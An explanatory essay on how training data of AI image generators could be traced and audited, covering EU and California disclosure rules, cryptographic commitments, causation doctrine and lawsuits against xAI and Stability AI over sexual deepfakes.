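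Developers were slow to comply. In January 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five documents to assess, none of them from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. By early December, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a public tracker based on that research, listed 80 summaries, including some from all six companies. It also listed 46 models that appeared to need a summary but had none that the researchers could find.

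Some summaries contain very little information. Midjourney's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) covers a popular family of image generators trained on more than a billion images. The company was supposed to list domain names such as "example.com" in the template, but it wrote that it had scraped ".com, .org, and .net as well as other global sites". Citing confidentiality, it also declined to name its crawlers, the programs that collect the pages. The AI Accountability Lab gave the summary a D for transparency and a D+ for usefulness.

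Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX image generators, received a B and a C for FLUX 3. Its *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) also reports more than a billion images. The company says it used no crawlers. It names no large public dataset and describes its third-party data as coming through "confidential commercial agreements". It also trained FLUX 3 on images generated by its earlier FLUX.1 and FLUX.2 models. Finding out what those models were trained on would require their summaries, but the AI Accountability Lab lists four versions of FLUX.2 among the models without one.

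A trace can also lead to another company. Getty Images' *Summary of Training Content* (2026) states that the company's generator depends on a model by Bria, an image-generation company, and links to Bria's summary. An investigator would have to examine both companies' records.

A summary of training data can earn a high grade without letting anyone look up a particular image. Blankvoort and colleagues gave Bria's summary for an earlier model a B+ and an A, but noted that the template requires little disclosure from a company that uses only licensed data. Bria's *Summary of Training General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) reports 479 million licensed images, and a photographer could not tell from that figure whether hers was included.

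### California's AB 2013

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems released since 2022 to publish a "high-level summary" of their training datasets. The summary must cover 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets and the number of data points, which developers may give in general ranges (California Legislature, *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*). Developers must also say when they collected the data, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

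An earlier draft of the law would have required developers to describe each dataset. Legislators replaced this with a summary partly because a developer's choice of datasets might be a trade secret, according to the law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup. The firm says a single summary covering all the datasets would arguably defeat the law's purpose, but some companies have published little more than that. Black Forest Labs' *Training Data Disclosure* (2026) describes a "proprietary mix" that includes data acquired from third parties, usage data and synthetic data.

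xAI sued California in December 2025, arguing that the law violates its right to free speech and would force it to reveal trade secrets. A federal judge refused to block the law in March 2026, and the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. Popular AI reports that the court had not published a decision by 28 November, so the law remains in force. The appeal concerns only whether to block the law temporarily, but Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that some legal experts fear a ruling for xAI could also undermine other transparency laws.

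The table compares what an outsider could learn about the lighthouse photograph from each type of record.

| Record | What it could reveal about the photograph | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Only what kinds of images are in the dataset | Voluntary |
| Content Credentials on an output | The generator and perhaps an uploaded photograph, but normally no training images | Voluntary, though the EU requires some machine-readable mark |
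| EU summary | At best, that the developer scraped the website or used a named public dataset | In force, with fines possible since August |
| AB 2013 summary | At best, the dataset's source or owner and when the developer collected it | In force during the appeal |
| Item-level record | Whether the developer used it, when, and for which model | Required by neither the EU summary nor AB 2013 |

A summary by category can still help an investigator weigh other evidence. For example, a positive membership test on a photograph is much more convincing if the developer's summary lists the website the photograph came from.

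### Confidential access for auditors

A developer could let an independent auditor examine its item-level record without publishing it. The auditor would answer narrow questions, such as whether version 3 contains a file with a particular hash. The photographer would find out whether the dataset includes her picture, and competitors would learn almost nothing about the rest of it. A child-protection body could check for known CSAM in the same way.

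The auditor would also have to check that the record is complete, for example by picking random files from the developer's storage and looking for their entries. If 1% of the files had no entry, a check of 500 would almost certainly reveal the problem, since the chance of missing it is

$$0.99^{500}\approx 0.7\%$$

If only one training file in a million had no entry in the developer's records, a random check of 500 files would have about a 0.05% chance of finding one. Random checks can therefore expose careless record-keeping, but they are unlikely to catch a developer that has removed the entries for a few embarrassing images. An auditor would need backups, download logs or a version of the record that the developer could not have changed to detect those removals.

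### Proving what a model trained on

Cryptography can provide such a version. Before training, the developer combines the hashes of all its images into one short code and publishes the code. The usual method is a Merkle tree. With four images whose hashes are $h_1$ to $h_4$, and a hash function $H$, it works like this:

$$h_{12}=H(h_1,h_2),\qquad h_{34}=H(h_3,h_4),\qquad r=H(h_{12},h_{34})$$

The developer publishes only $r$. To prove later that the third image was on the list, it reveals $h_4$ and $h_{12}$. Anyone with the image can compute $h_3$, combine it with $h_4$, combine the result with $h_{12}$ and check that the answer is $r$. If the developer had changed any entry after publishing $r$, the answer would not match it.

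The proof stays short for very large datasets because each extra hash doubles the number of images the tree can hold. For a list of 5.5 billion images, the proof needs only 33 hashes, or about one kilobyte. If the developer sorts the hashes before building the tree, it can also prove that a file is absent by revealing the two neighbouring entries that the file's hash would fall between. An auditor would need to confirm that the list is sorted, and the proof would not rule out a resized copy of the file.

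The published code shows that the list hasn't changed, but not that the model trained on the images in it. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a way to check this. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training and commits in advance to the random choices used in training. A verifier then picks some of the intervals, repeats the training from one saved copy to the next, and checks that the weights come out nearly the same. The verifier can also test whether each saved copy has an unusually low loss on the images it was supposedly just trained on, because models briefly fit recent data more closely.

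These checks make it hard to substitute a completely different dataset, but a few undisclosed images could go undetected. If a developer added such images in only one interval and the verifier repeated 1% of the intervals, the verifier would have a 99% chance of skipping that one. The verifier also has to see the training data.

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to show anyone the data, because it proves mathematically that a calculation was carried out correctly without revealing the inputs. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Abbaszadeh and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to prove each training step of a network with 10 million weights. At that speed, proving 100,000 steps would take almost three years, and commercial image generators have billions of weights. For now, an auditor with access to the data is much more practical.

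### Trade secrets, privacy and cost

xAI's lawsuit makes the case for secrecy. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its argument that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". xAI later added that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what to collect. California replies that the law asks only for high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal.

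xAI's concern is a reasonable objection to publishing a full item-level record, which would let a competitor copy years of work on selecting data. It is a much weaker objection to telling one photographer about one photograph. The developer or auditor would have to limit the number of requests, though, because a competitor that could check millions of hashes could work out much of the dataset.

Privacy is harder to deal with, because a detailed record can itself be harmful. An entry might show that a woman's picture came from a support forum for patients, and the web address might include her name. If she asks the developer to delete her data, keeping the entry might violate her rights, but deleting it would remove the proof that the developer had used her picture. One compromise is to delete the image, address and caption but keep the hash under restricted access. Whether data protection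 law allows this may depend on the case, since anyone who has the original file can still link the hash to a person. Stephenson Harwood's *Neural Network* (2026) reports that European regulators opened a consultation in July 2026 on draft guidelines for how that law applies to data collection for generative AI.

Cost is the weakest objection to keeping records of data that a developer downloads itself. At 500 bytes per entry, a record of 5.5 billion images would take up about 2.8 terabytes, which fits on one hard drive. Hashing each file as it arrives adds little work to the download, and LAION, a non-profit, hashed its dataset. Keeping the record accurate through every filter, copy and new version takes more staff time.

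Data bought from other companies is harder to trace, because the buyer may never learn where each image came from. The buyer could make providing that information a condition of the purchase. Bria says it requires its suppliers to keep detailed documentation of who owned the rights to their data.

Reconstructing a record after training can be far more expensive than keeping one during training, or impossible if the links to the data no longer work. For models released before August 2025, the European Commission lets developers leave gaps in their training data summaries if they can't find the required information or could recover it only at disproportionate cost. They must explain any gaps.

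## What a trace can prove about responsibility

Even if a developer's records show that it trained on a certain photograph, and an attribution method ranks that photograph first for a harmful picture, it still isn't clear who is responsible for the picture. Many people helped make it possible, and a court would ask something different about each.

### Who might have to answer

The rules vary between countries, so this is only a rough guide:

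| Possible defendant | Typical claim | What the claimant needs to show |
|---|---|---|
| Source website | It hosted an illegal or private image | The image was on the site, and the owner knew about it or ignored a request to remove it |
| Dataset compiler | It collected or distributed such images | What the dataset contained, and what the compiler knew or should have checked |
| Model developer | It kept illegal images, screened its data carelessly or released an unsafe model | The images were in its files, or it took less care than it should have |
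| Host of the service | It generated or spread the picture | The picture came from the service, and the safeguards were inadequate |
| Fine-tuner | They adapted a model to make such pictures | The adapted model or its training images, and a link to the picture |
| User | They made the picture | A prompt, an upload, an account or a seized device |

None of these claims requires an influence score. A score would matter more if a photographer wanted payment for her work's contribution to an output, or if a victim argued that training on her photograph caused the model to produce a particular image.

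One company can fill several of these roles. xAI, renamed SpaceXAI in July 2026, develops Grok, runs it and spreads its pictures through X. Lawyers suing the company also allege that it licenses Grok to other companies' apps and generates those apps' pictures on its own servers, according to Lieff Cabraser's *AI-generated Child Pornography Deepfake Litigation*. If so, xAI may host pictures that users made in an app with a different name.

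### The argument from causation

Someone who supplied training images could defend themselves like this:

1. A person is responsible for a picture only if they helped to cause it.
2. They helped to cause it only if the picture would have been different without their contribution.
3. A large model would have produced practically the same picture without any one supplier's images.
4. Therefore no supplier is responsible for the picture.

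Lawyers call the second step the but-for test. Attribution decay, the finding that single sources matter less as datasets grow, gives the third step some support.

The argument is a much better defense for suppliers than for the developer, because a model might not need any particular website but would not exist if nobody had trained it.

The second step is also less precise than it looks. In *Engaging the many‑hands problem of generative‑AI outputs*, Khosrowi, Finn and Clark (2024) use a similar test to decide who deserves credit for a generated image: "take X away, what would the output Y have looked like?" They point out that the answer can depend on whether we mean the exact image, pixel by pixel, or one roughly like it.

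A court has to choose how to describe the outcome Y before any counterfactual test can help it, because the description greatly affects which training images count as necessary. Removing almost any training image would change a few pixels, so if Y is the exact picture, nearly every image was necessary. If Y is "a sexual picture of this woman", perhaps none was. The woman presumably cares about the second description, since a slightly different fake would have hurt her just as much.

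Khosrowi and colleagues also consider control, meaning how precisely and reliably someone can steer the output. A user who refines a prompt 20 times has more control than one who types three words and accepts whatever appears. Khosrowi and colleagues hold developers responsible for a system's general tendencies, though developers usually have no direct part in a specific output. This kind of responsibility fits a complaint about an unsafe product better than one about a single image.

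Their framework is mainly about credit, though, and blame works differently. A burglar's lookout who could easily have been replaced deserves little credit for the burglary's success, but he is still guilty.

### When no contributor was necessary

Suppose five websites each supply 1,000 private sexual images, posted without consent, and a model needs about 3,000 to learn to make convincing pictures of that kind. If any one site had refused, the model would still have had 4,000. Under the but-for test, no site therefore counts as a cause, although the model could not have learned this if all five had refused.

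That result is hard to accept, and lawyers and philosophers have proposed several ways to avoid it. One is to treat the sites as joint causes. In 1985 the legal scholar Richard Wright, building on work by H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré, argued that something is a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the result. Any three of the five sites would have been sufficient, and each site is necessary within a group of three, so all five count as causes.

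Wright's test counts too many people as causes. A sixth site with a single image could complete a set of 3,000, and the family photographs from which the model learned what faces look like would be in every sufficient set. The test can show why the five sites are causes, but not which contributors did anything wrong.

Another approach is to ask whether someone made a material contribution to the harm, meaning more than a trivial one. In *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), a foundry worker had inhaled harmful dust from two sources, and his employer was at fault for only one of them. He could not prove that he would have stayed healthy without the dust from that source. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled for him anyway because that dust had materially contributed to his disease.

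The dust is a fairly good analogy for training, in which many images gradually change the same weights. A website that supplied 1,000 of the 5,000 relevant images probably made a material contribution. That claim would be much harder to make about one image among billions.

A court can also divide responsibility by share of the risk. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman blamed her cancer on a drug her mother had taken in pregnancy but could not identify the company that made the pills. The California Supreme Court let her hold drug makers liable in proportion to their shares of the market. If a court applied this rule to the five websites and valued the harm at $100,000, each would pay $20,000.

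Counting images is a crude way to measure shares of responsibility, because one heavily duplicated photograph can affect a model more than a thousand ordinary ones. Influence scores might one day be a better measure, but they are still unreliable, and suppliers and developers can manipulate them.

The US Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Paroline v. United States* (2014). A woman whose childhood abuse images had circulated widely sought about $3.4 million from a man who had possessed two of them. Thousands of other people had her images, so her losses would have been almost the same without him. The court ruled that he still had to pay, but only an amount that reflected his relative role in causing her losses. Congress later set a minimum of $3,000 for such payments.

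*Paroline* seems to me the wrong basis for a rule about every training image, because the defendant had already committed a crime by possessing the pictures.

A photographer who posts a picture of a beach has done nothing wrong, however much the picture influences a model. But if a developer or supplier broke the law, the ruling gives a court grounds to reject the defence that thousands of others did the same. Influence could help the court decide how much that defendant should pay.

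### Claims that need no influence score

Possession is the simplest example. In many countries, a developer that knowingly keeps CSAM commits a crime even if it never trains a model on it. A hash match can show that the developer had the file. It is usually harder to prove that the developer knew about it, and the best evidence may be an internal message or an earlier warning.

Copyright cases can work in a similar way. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors at least $1.5 billion because it had downloaded books from pirate sites. The payment, about $3,000 per book, depended on whether the book was among the downloaded files. The authors needed a reliable list of those files, but they did not have to show that any book had influenced the output of Anthropic's models.

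A claim about careless screening or release may not need a list. The claimant can examine whether the developer compared its data with hash lists, tested the model for abusive output and blocked obvious misuse. Watwe reports in *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* that a woman sued xAI in January 2026 for negligence, defective design and public nuisance, among other things. She wants to represent everyone Grok showed in a sexualised image without their consent.

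Negligence still involves causation, but the question is whether the picture would exist if the company had taken proper care. Better screening of the training data might not have prevented the picture, since models can combine what they learn from lawful images. A block on undressing people in uploaded photographs would have stopped many such pictures. Victims may therefore find it easier to win a claim about missing safeguards than one about training data.

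Legislators can avoid the question by banning a type of tool. According to CyberScoop's *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images, videos*, a new Minnesota law bans "nudification" technology, with a $500,000 fine each time an AI tool makes or alters a sexually explicit image. Musk sued the state's attorney general in July, arguing that the ban violates the right to free speech.

### The suit against xAI and Stability AI

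In March 2026 three Tennessee teenagers sued xAI in a federal court in California. In July they amended the complaint to add two plaintiffs and a second defendant, Stability AI. Lieff Cabraser, one of the law firms representing them, accuses Stability AI of training its early models on a dataset "known to contain CSAM". CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands* also reports an allegation that the company knew the dataset contained CSAM when it released Stable Diffusion 1.0.

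The proposed classes, however, cover people in the US whose real childhood photographs someone used, through Grok or an app built on Stability AI's models, to produce sexually explicit content. Membership doesn't depend on training data, so a survivor whose abuse images were in LAION-5B could belong only if someone had also put a picture of her into Grok or one of the apps. A girl could belong even if her photograph was never in any training set.

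The plaintiffs therefore need to trace the pictures to an app and a model, which they could do without identifying any training images. According to WHYY's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material*, the complaint alleges that the app used on the three teenagers' photographs "relied on Stability AI's image-producing tools". To prove this, their lawyers would want the app maker's records, including any that show which version of the model it used and whether anyone had fine-tuned it.

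The allegation about training could still help to show that Stability AI was careless. Some of it has good support, since Thiel's audit found links to CSAM in LAION-5B, and Stability AI used parts of that dataset. But Thiel published the audit in December 2023, more than a year after the first Stable Diffusion came out, so it can't show what the company knew at release, though internal documents from 2022 might.

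The plaintiffs would find it even harder to show that CSAM in the training data caused these particular pictures. They would need evidence that the model could not have made them without that material, and research on how models combine concepts suggests that it probably could have.

The argument about design looks stronger. It is that Stability AI tightened its restrictions in Stable Diffusion 2 and then loosened them because users objected, which fits the company's announcement of less restrictive filtering. Research cited by WHYY found that a later version produced a higher proportion of explicit content than version 2, and that version 2 was much less popular than the models before and after it. This suggests that a safer model was possible and that the company had a commercial reason to abandon it, but it does not prove that the company acted for that reason.

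Stability AI did not respond to WHYY or CyberScoop. It could argue that it does not see what people do with an open model, and that the app's maker and user chose to misuse it. The plaintiffs say this misuse was foreseeable. A court that agrees could hold the company partly responsible even though other people made the pictures.

The allegations against xAI are mostly about a service the company ran itself. One plaintiff says her stepfather used Grok to make about 7,000 sexual images from one photograph of her as a child. According to the complaint, xAI's report to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) included the original photograph but none of the generated images, and xAI did not give investigators the stepfather's IP address when they asked for it. The company did not respond to requests for comment. If the allegation is true, xAI withheld the information that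 would have made the images easiest to trace, which was who had requested them.

### The suit over a survivor's abuse images

On 26 August 2026 another woman sued xAI in the same federal district. Images of her abuse as a young child have circulated for about two decades. She alleges that xAI trained Grok on those images and that Grok has generated new ones of her. She also alleges that the company uses Grok's abusive output as further training data, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*.

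The July complaint alleges that Stability AI trained on a dataset containing CSAM, but not that the plaintiffs' own images were in it. The suit against xAI alleges that the woman's own images were in the training set. The known evidence for that is thin. The Star's *Child abuse victim sues Musk's xAI over AI-generated images* says that, according to the suit, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection identified the AI-generated material showing her. That would be good evidence that the pictures depict her, but not that Grok trained on her images, because a user could have uploaded one of the old images and asked Grok to alter it.

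The complaint also relies on Grok's terms of service, which treat posts on X as training material. Her images could have reached the training set if someone posted them on X, but the terms don't show that the images did reach it or that xAI's filters failed to remove them.

CyberScoop reports an allegation that the "well known hash-values" of her images have appeared in deepfakes made with Grok. A newly generated picture would have a new cryptographic hash, so an exact match would mean someone had shared an old file. A perceptual match could mean that a user had lightly edited an old image, or that the model had memorised one. Memorisation is a real possibility here because models are most likely to memorise widely copied images.

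xAI's records could separate these explanations:

| Possible finding | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| The user uploaded an old image of her | Her likeness came from the upload, so the picture says little about training |
| Text prompts alone repeatedly produced recognisable pictures of her | The model almost certainly trained on images of her |
| Her images' hashes match files in the training set | xAI had the images and probably trained on them, but they may not have influenced a given picture |
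| No hashes match | The files checked include no exact copies, though altered copies could remain |

xAI did not respond to CyberScoop's questions about the suit. In January, months before the woman sued, Musk had written that he was aware of "literally zero" naked underage images made by Grok, and that it would refuse to produce anything illegal. He also implied that users were mainly responsible for what they made with it.

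### xAI's case against a user

xAI made much the same argument in court in July, when it sued a South Carolina man whom police had arrested on charges of sexually exploiting minors. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, says it is thought to be the first time an AI company has sued a user over what its own system produced. xAI alleges that he designed prompts to defeat Grok's safeguards and broke its terms of service.

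xAI also wants the user it is suing to cover its costs if his victims sue the company, as Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) explains. It relies on an indemnity clause in its terms, which requires users to pay for such claims. Even if xAI wins its case against him, the clause would only determine who pays in the end. The victims never agreed to it, so it should not stop them from suing xAI, and one man probably could not pay a large judgment.

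If the allegations are true, the pictures would not exist without both the man's prompts and Grok. The man and Grok are therefore both causes under the but-for test, which gives a court no reason to choose between them.

In its complaint, xAI says it had suspended 52,222 accounts and made 73,604 reports to NCMEC in 2026, leading to at least 244 arrests. Lieff Cabraser says NCMEC found that 90% of xAI's reports were not actionable because they lacked information about the user. Both claims could be true, since a company can send many reports that police can't use.

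### What judges have decided about Grok so far

Judges have ruled on some procedural questions in a separate class action that women brought over sexual deepfakes. Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says* reports that a California judge found the women's fear of retaliation reasonable and let them keep their names secret. A judge later refused to pause the case or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

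xAI had relied on its terms of service in that case too. The plaintiffs replied that it had produced no screenshots of its sign-up screens and had not said which plaintiff saw which one, according to KQED. Even a company with detailed logs of its users' prompts may struggle to prove what those users agreed to.

None of these rulings decides whether xAI is liable or what it trained Grok on. On 23 November, Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026) reported that two state attorneys general were also suing several of Musk's companies over Grok's sexualised images.

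### Whether a model's weights contain copies

If the law treated a model's weights as containing a copy of an abuse image, anyone who downloaded the model might possess that image. Courts have considered whether weights contain copies of training data mainly in copyright cases, and they have disagreed.

In the Getty Images case, the English High Court accepted that an "article" in copyright law can be intangible (Wilkins, 2025, *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*), so a model could in principle be an infringing copy. But the judge found that Stable Diffusion's final weights "have never contained or stored an infringing copy" (Sookman, 2025), and that it made no difference that Stability AI had copied photographs during training.

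Tobitt (2025) reports that Getty had dropped its claim about the training itself because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. Even perfect proof that a company used a photograph may therefore be useless if it did so in another country. Getty's appeal concerns the meaning of "infringing copy".

A week after the Getty judgment, a Munich court ruled differently in a case that GEMA, a German music-rights society, had brought against OpenAI. It found that OpenAI's language models contained copies of song lyrics, because simple prompts made the models reproduce the lyrics almost word for word. The judgment was open to appeal.

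The two rulings conflict less than they appear to, because they applied different laws and GEMA had much clearer evidence of memorisation. In the US, the artists' case *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (2024) is at an earlier stage. The judge dismissed some claims and let others continue, but a judge at that stage assumes the allegations are true, so the order doesn't establish what the weights contain.

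None of these cases concerned CSAM, and criminal courts may define possession differently. Under the English approach, prosecutors would need to look for abuse images in a developer's stored files. Under the German approach, a model that could reproduce a known abuse image might itself be illegal to keep.

Some versions of Stable Diffusion produced pictures with Getty's watermark, which the Getty judge found infringed its trade marks in limited circumstances. Mondaq reports that the judge held Stability AI responsible, rather than the user, because the company controlled the training data. This is close to Khosrowi and colleagues' idea of control. The judge's reasoning might not carry over to CSAM, because people who make CSAM usually intend to, while few users want a watermark.

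### Getting evidence from the company

Most of the evidence in these cases belongs to the defendants. In a US civil case, each side can demand relevant documents and data from the other through a process called discovery, and if a company refuses, a judge can order it to comply. Trade secrecy is a weaker objection to discovery than to publishing a record, because the judge can restrict who sees the material. In 2024 OpenAI agreed to let lawyers for a group of authors inspect its training data in a secure room, on a computer without internet access.

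Lawyers could not inspect CSAM in the same way. US law requires the government or the court to keep control of such material in criminal cases, and a civil court would have to be at least as careful. In the August suit, the practical solution would be for xAI to hash its training files and for NCMEC or another authorised body to compare those hashes with the hashes of the woman's images. Her lawyers would then learn the number of matches without seeing any of the images.

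They would also need to know how xAI produced the list of files. Checking only the current dataset would miss images that the company used for an earlier version of Grok and then deleted. Membership tests could not replace the list, because they are too unreliable to prove that a particular image was in a training set.

Companies have to preserve relevant evidence once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit. If a company deliberately destroys electronic records to keep them from the other side, a US judge can tell the jury to assume that the records were unfavourable to the company. This doesn't help much against a company that never kept records.

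### Money, deletion and new safeguards

The August suit relies on Masha's Law, which lets victims of federal child pornography offences recover at least $150,000 per violation, according to The Star. The minimum matters because a victim could rarely prove how much of her suffering came from one company. The total depends on what a court counts as a violation. If each of the 7,000 images in the July suit counted separately, the minimum for that plaintiff would exceed $1 billion.

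Both groups of plaintiffs also want court orders to prevent further harm. The plaintiffs in the July suit ask for better safeguards, which could help people whose photographs have never been in a training set. The survivor wants xAI to destroy any illegal material it holds, but deleting the files would not change a model that had already trained on them.

A more drastic remedy is to delete the model. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, required the photo-storage company Everalbum to delete face-recognition models it had developed using customers' photographs. The agency had accused the company of misleading customers about how it used their pictures. The agency did not have to show how much any one photograph had affected the models.

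The main argument for deleting the model is that a company shouldn't keep the benefit of data it had no right to use. If it only had to delete the files, it could train on them and keep the resulting model. The argument against is that deleting the model may be disproportionate when a few illegal images entered a dataset of billions by accident, particularly if they had no measurable effect on the model. Anthropic's settlement with a group of authors required it to destroy the pirated files but not its models.

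Unlearning could be a compromise, but a court would need a way to check that it worked, and later fine-tuning might undo it. Retraining without the images is more certain. A large company could afford to retrain a model like the early Stable Diffusion, though newer models may cost far more.

Deletion works best for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, since nobody can recall the copies of a model that has been released openly. A court should also make sure someone has recorded the hashes of the training files before a company deletes anything, because other victims may not yet know their images were among those files.
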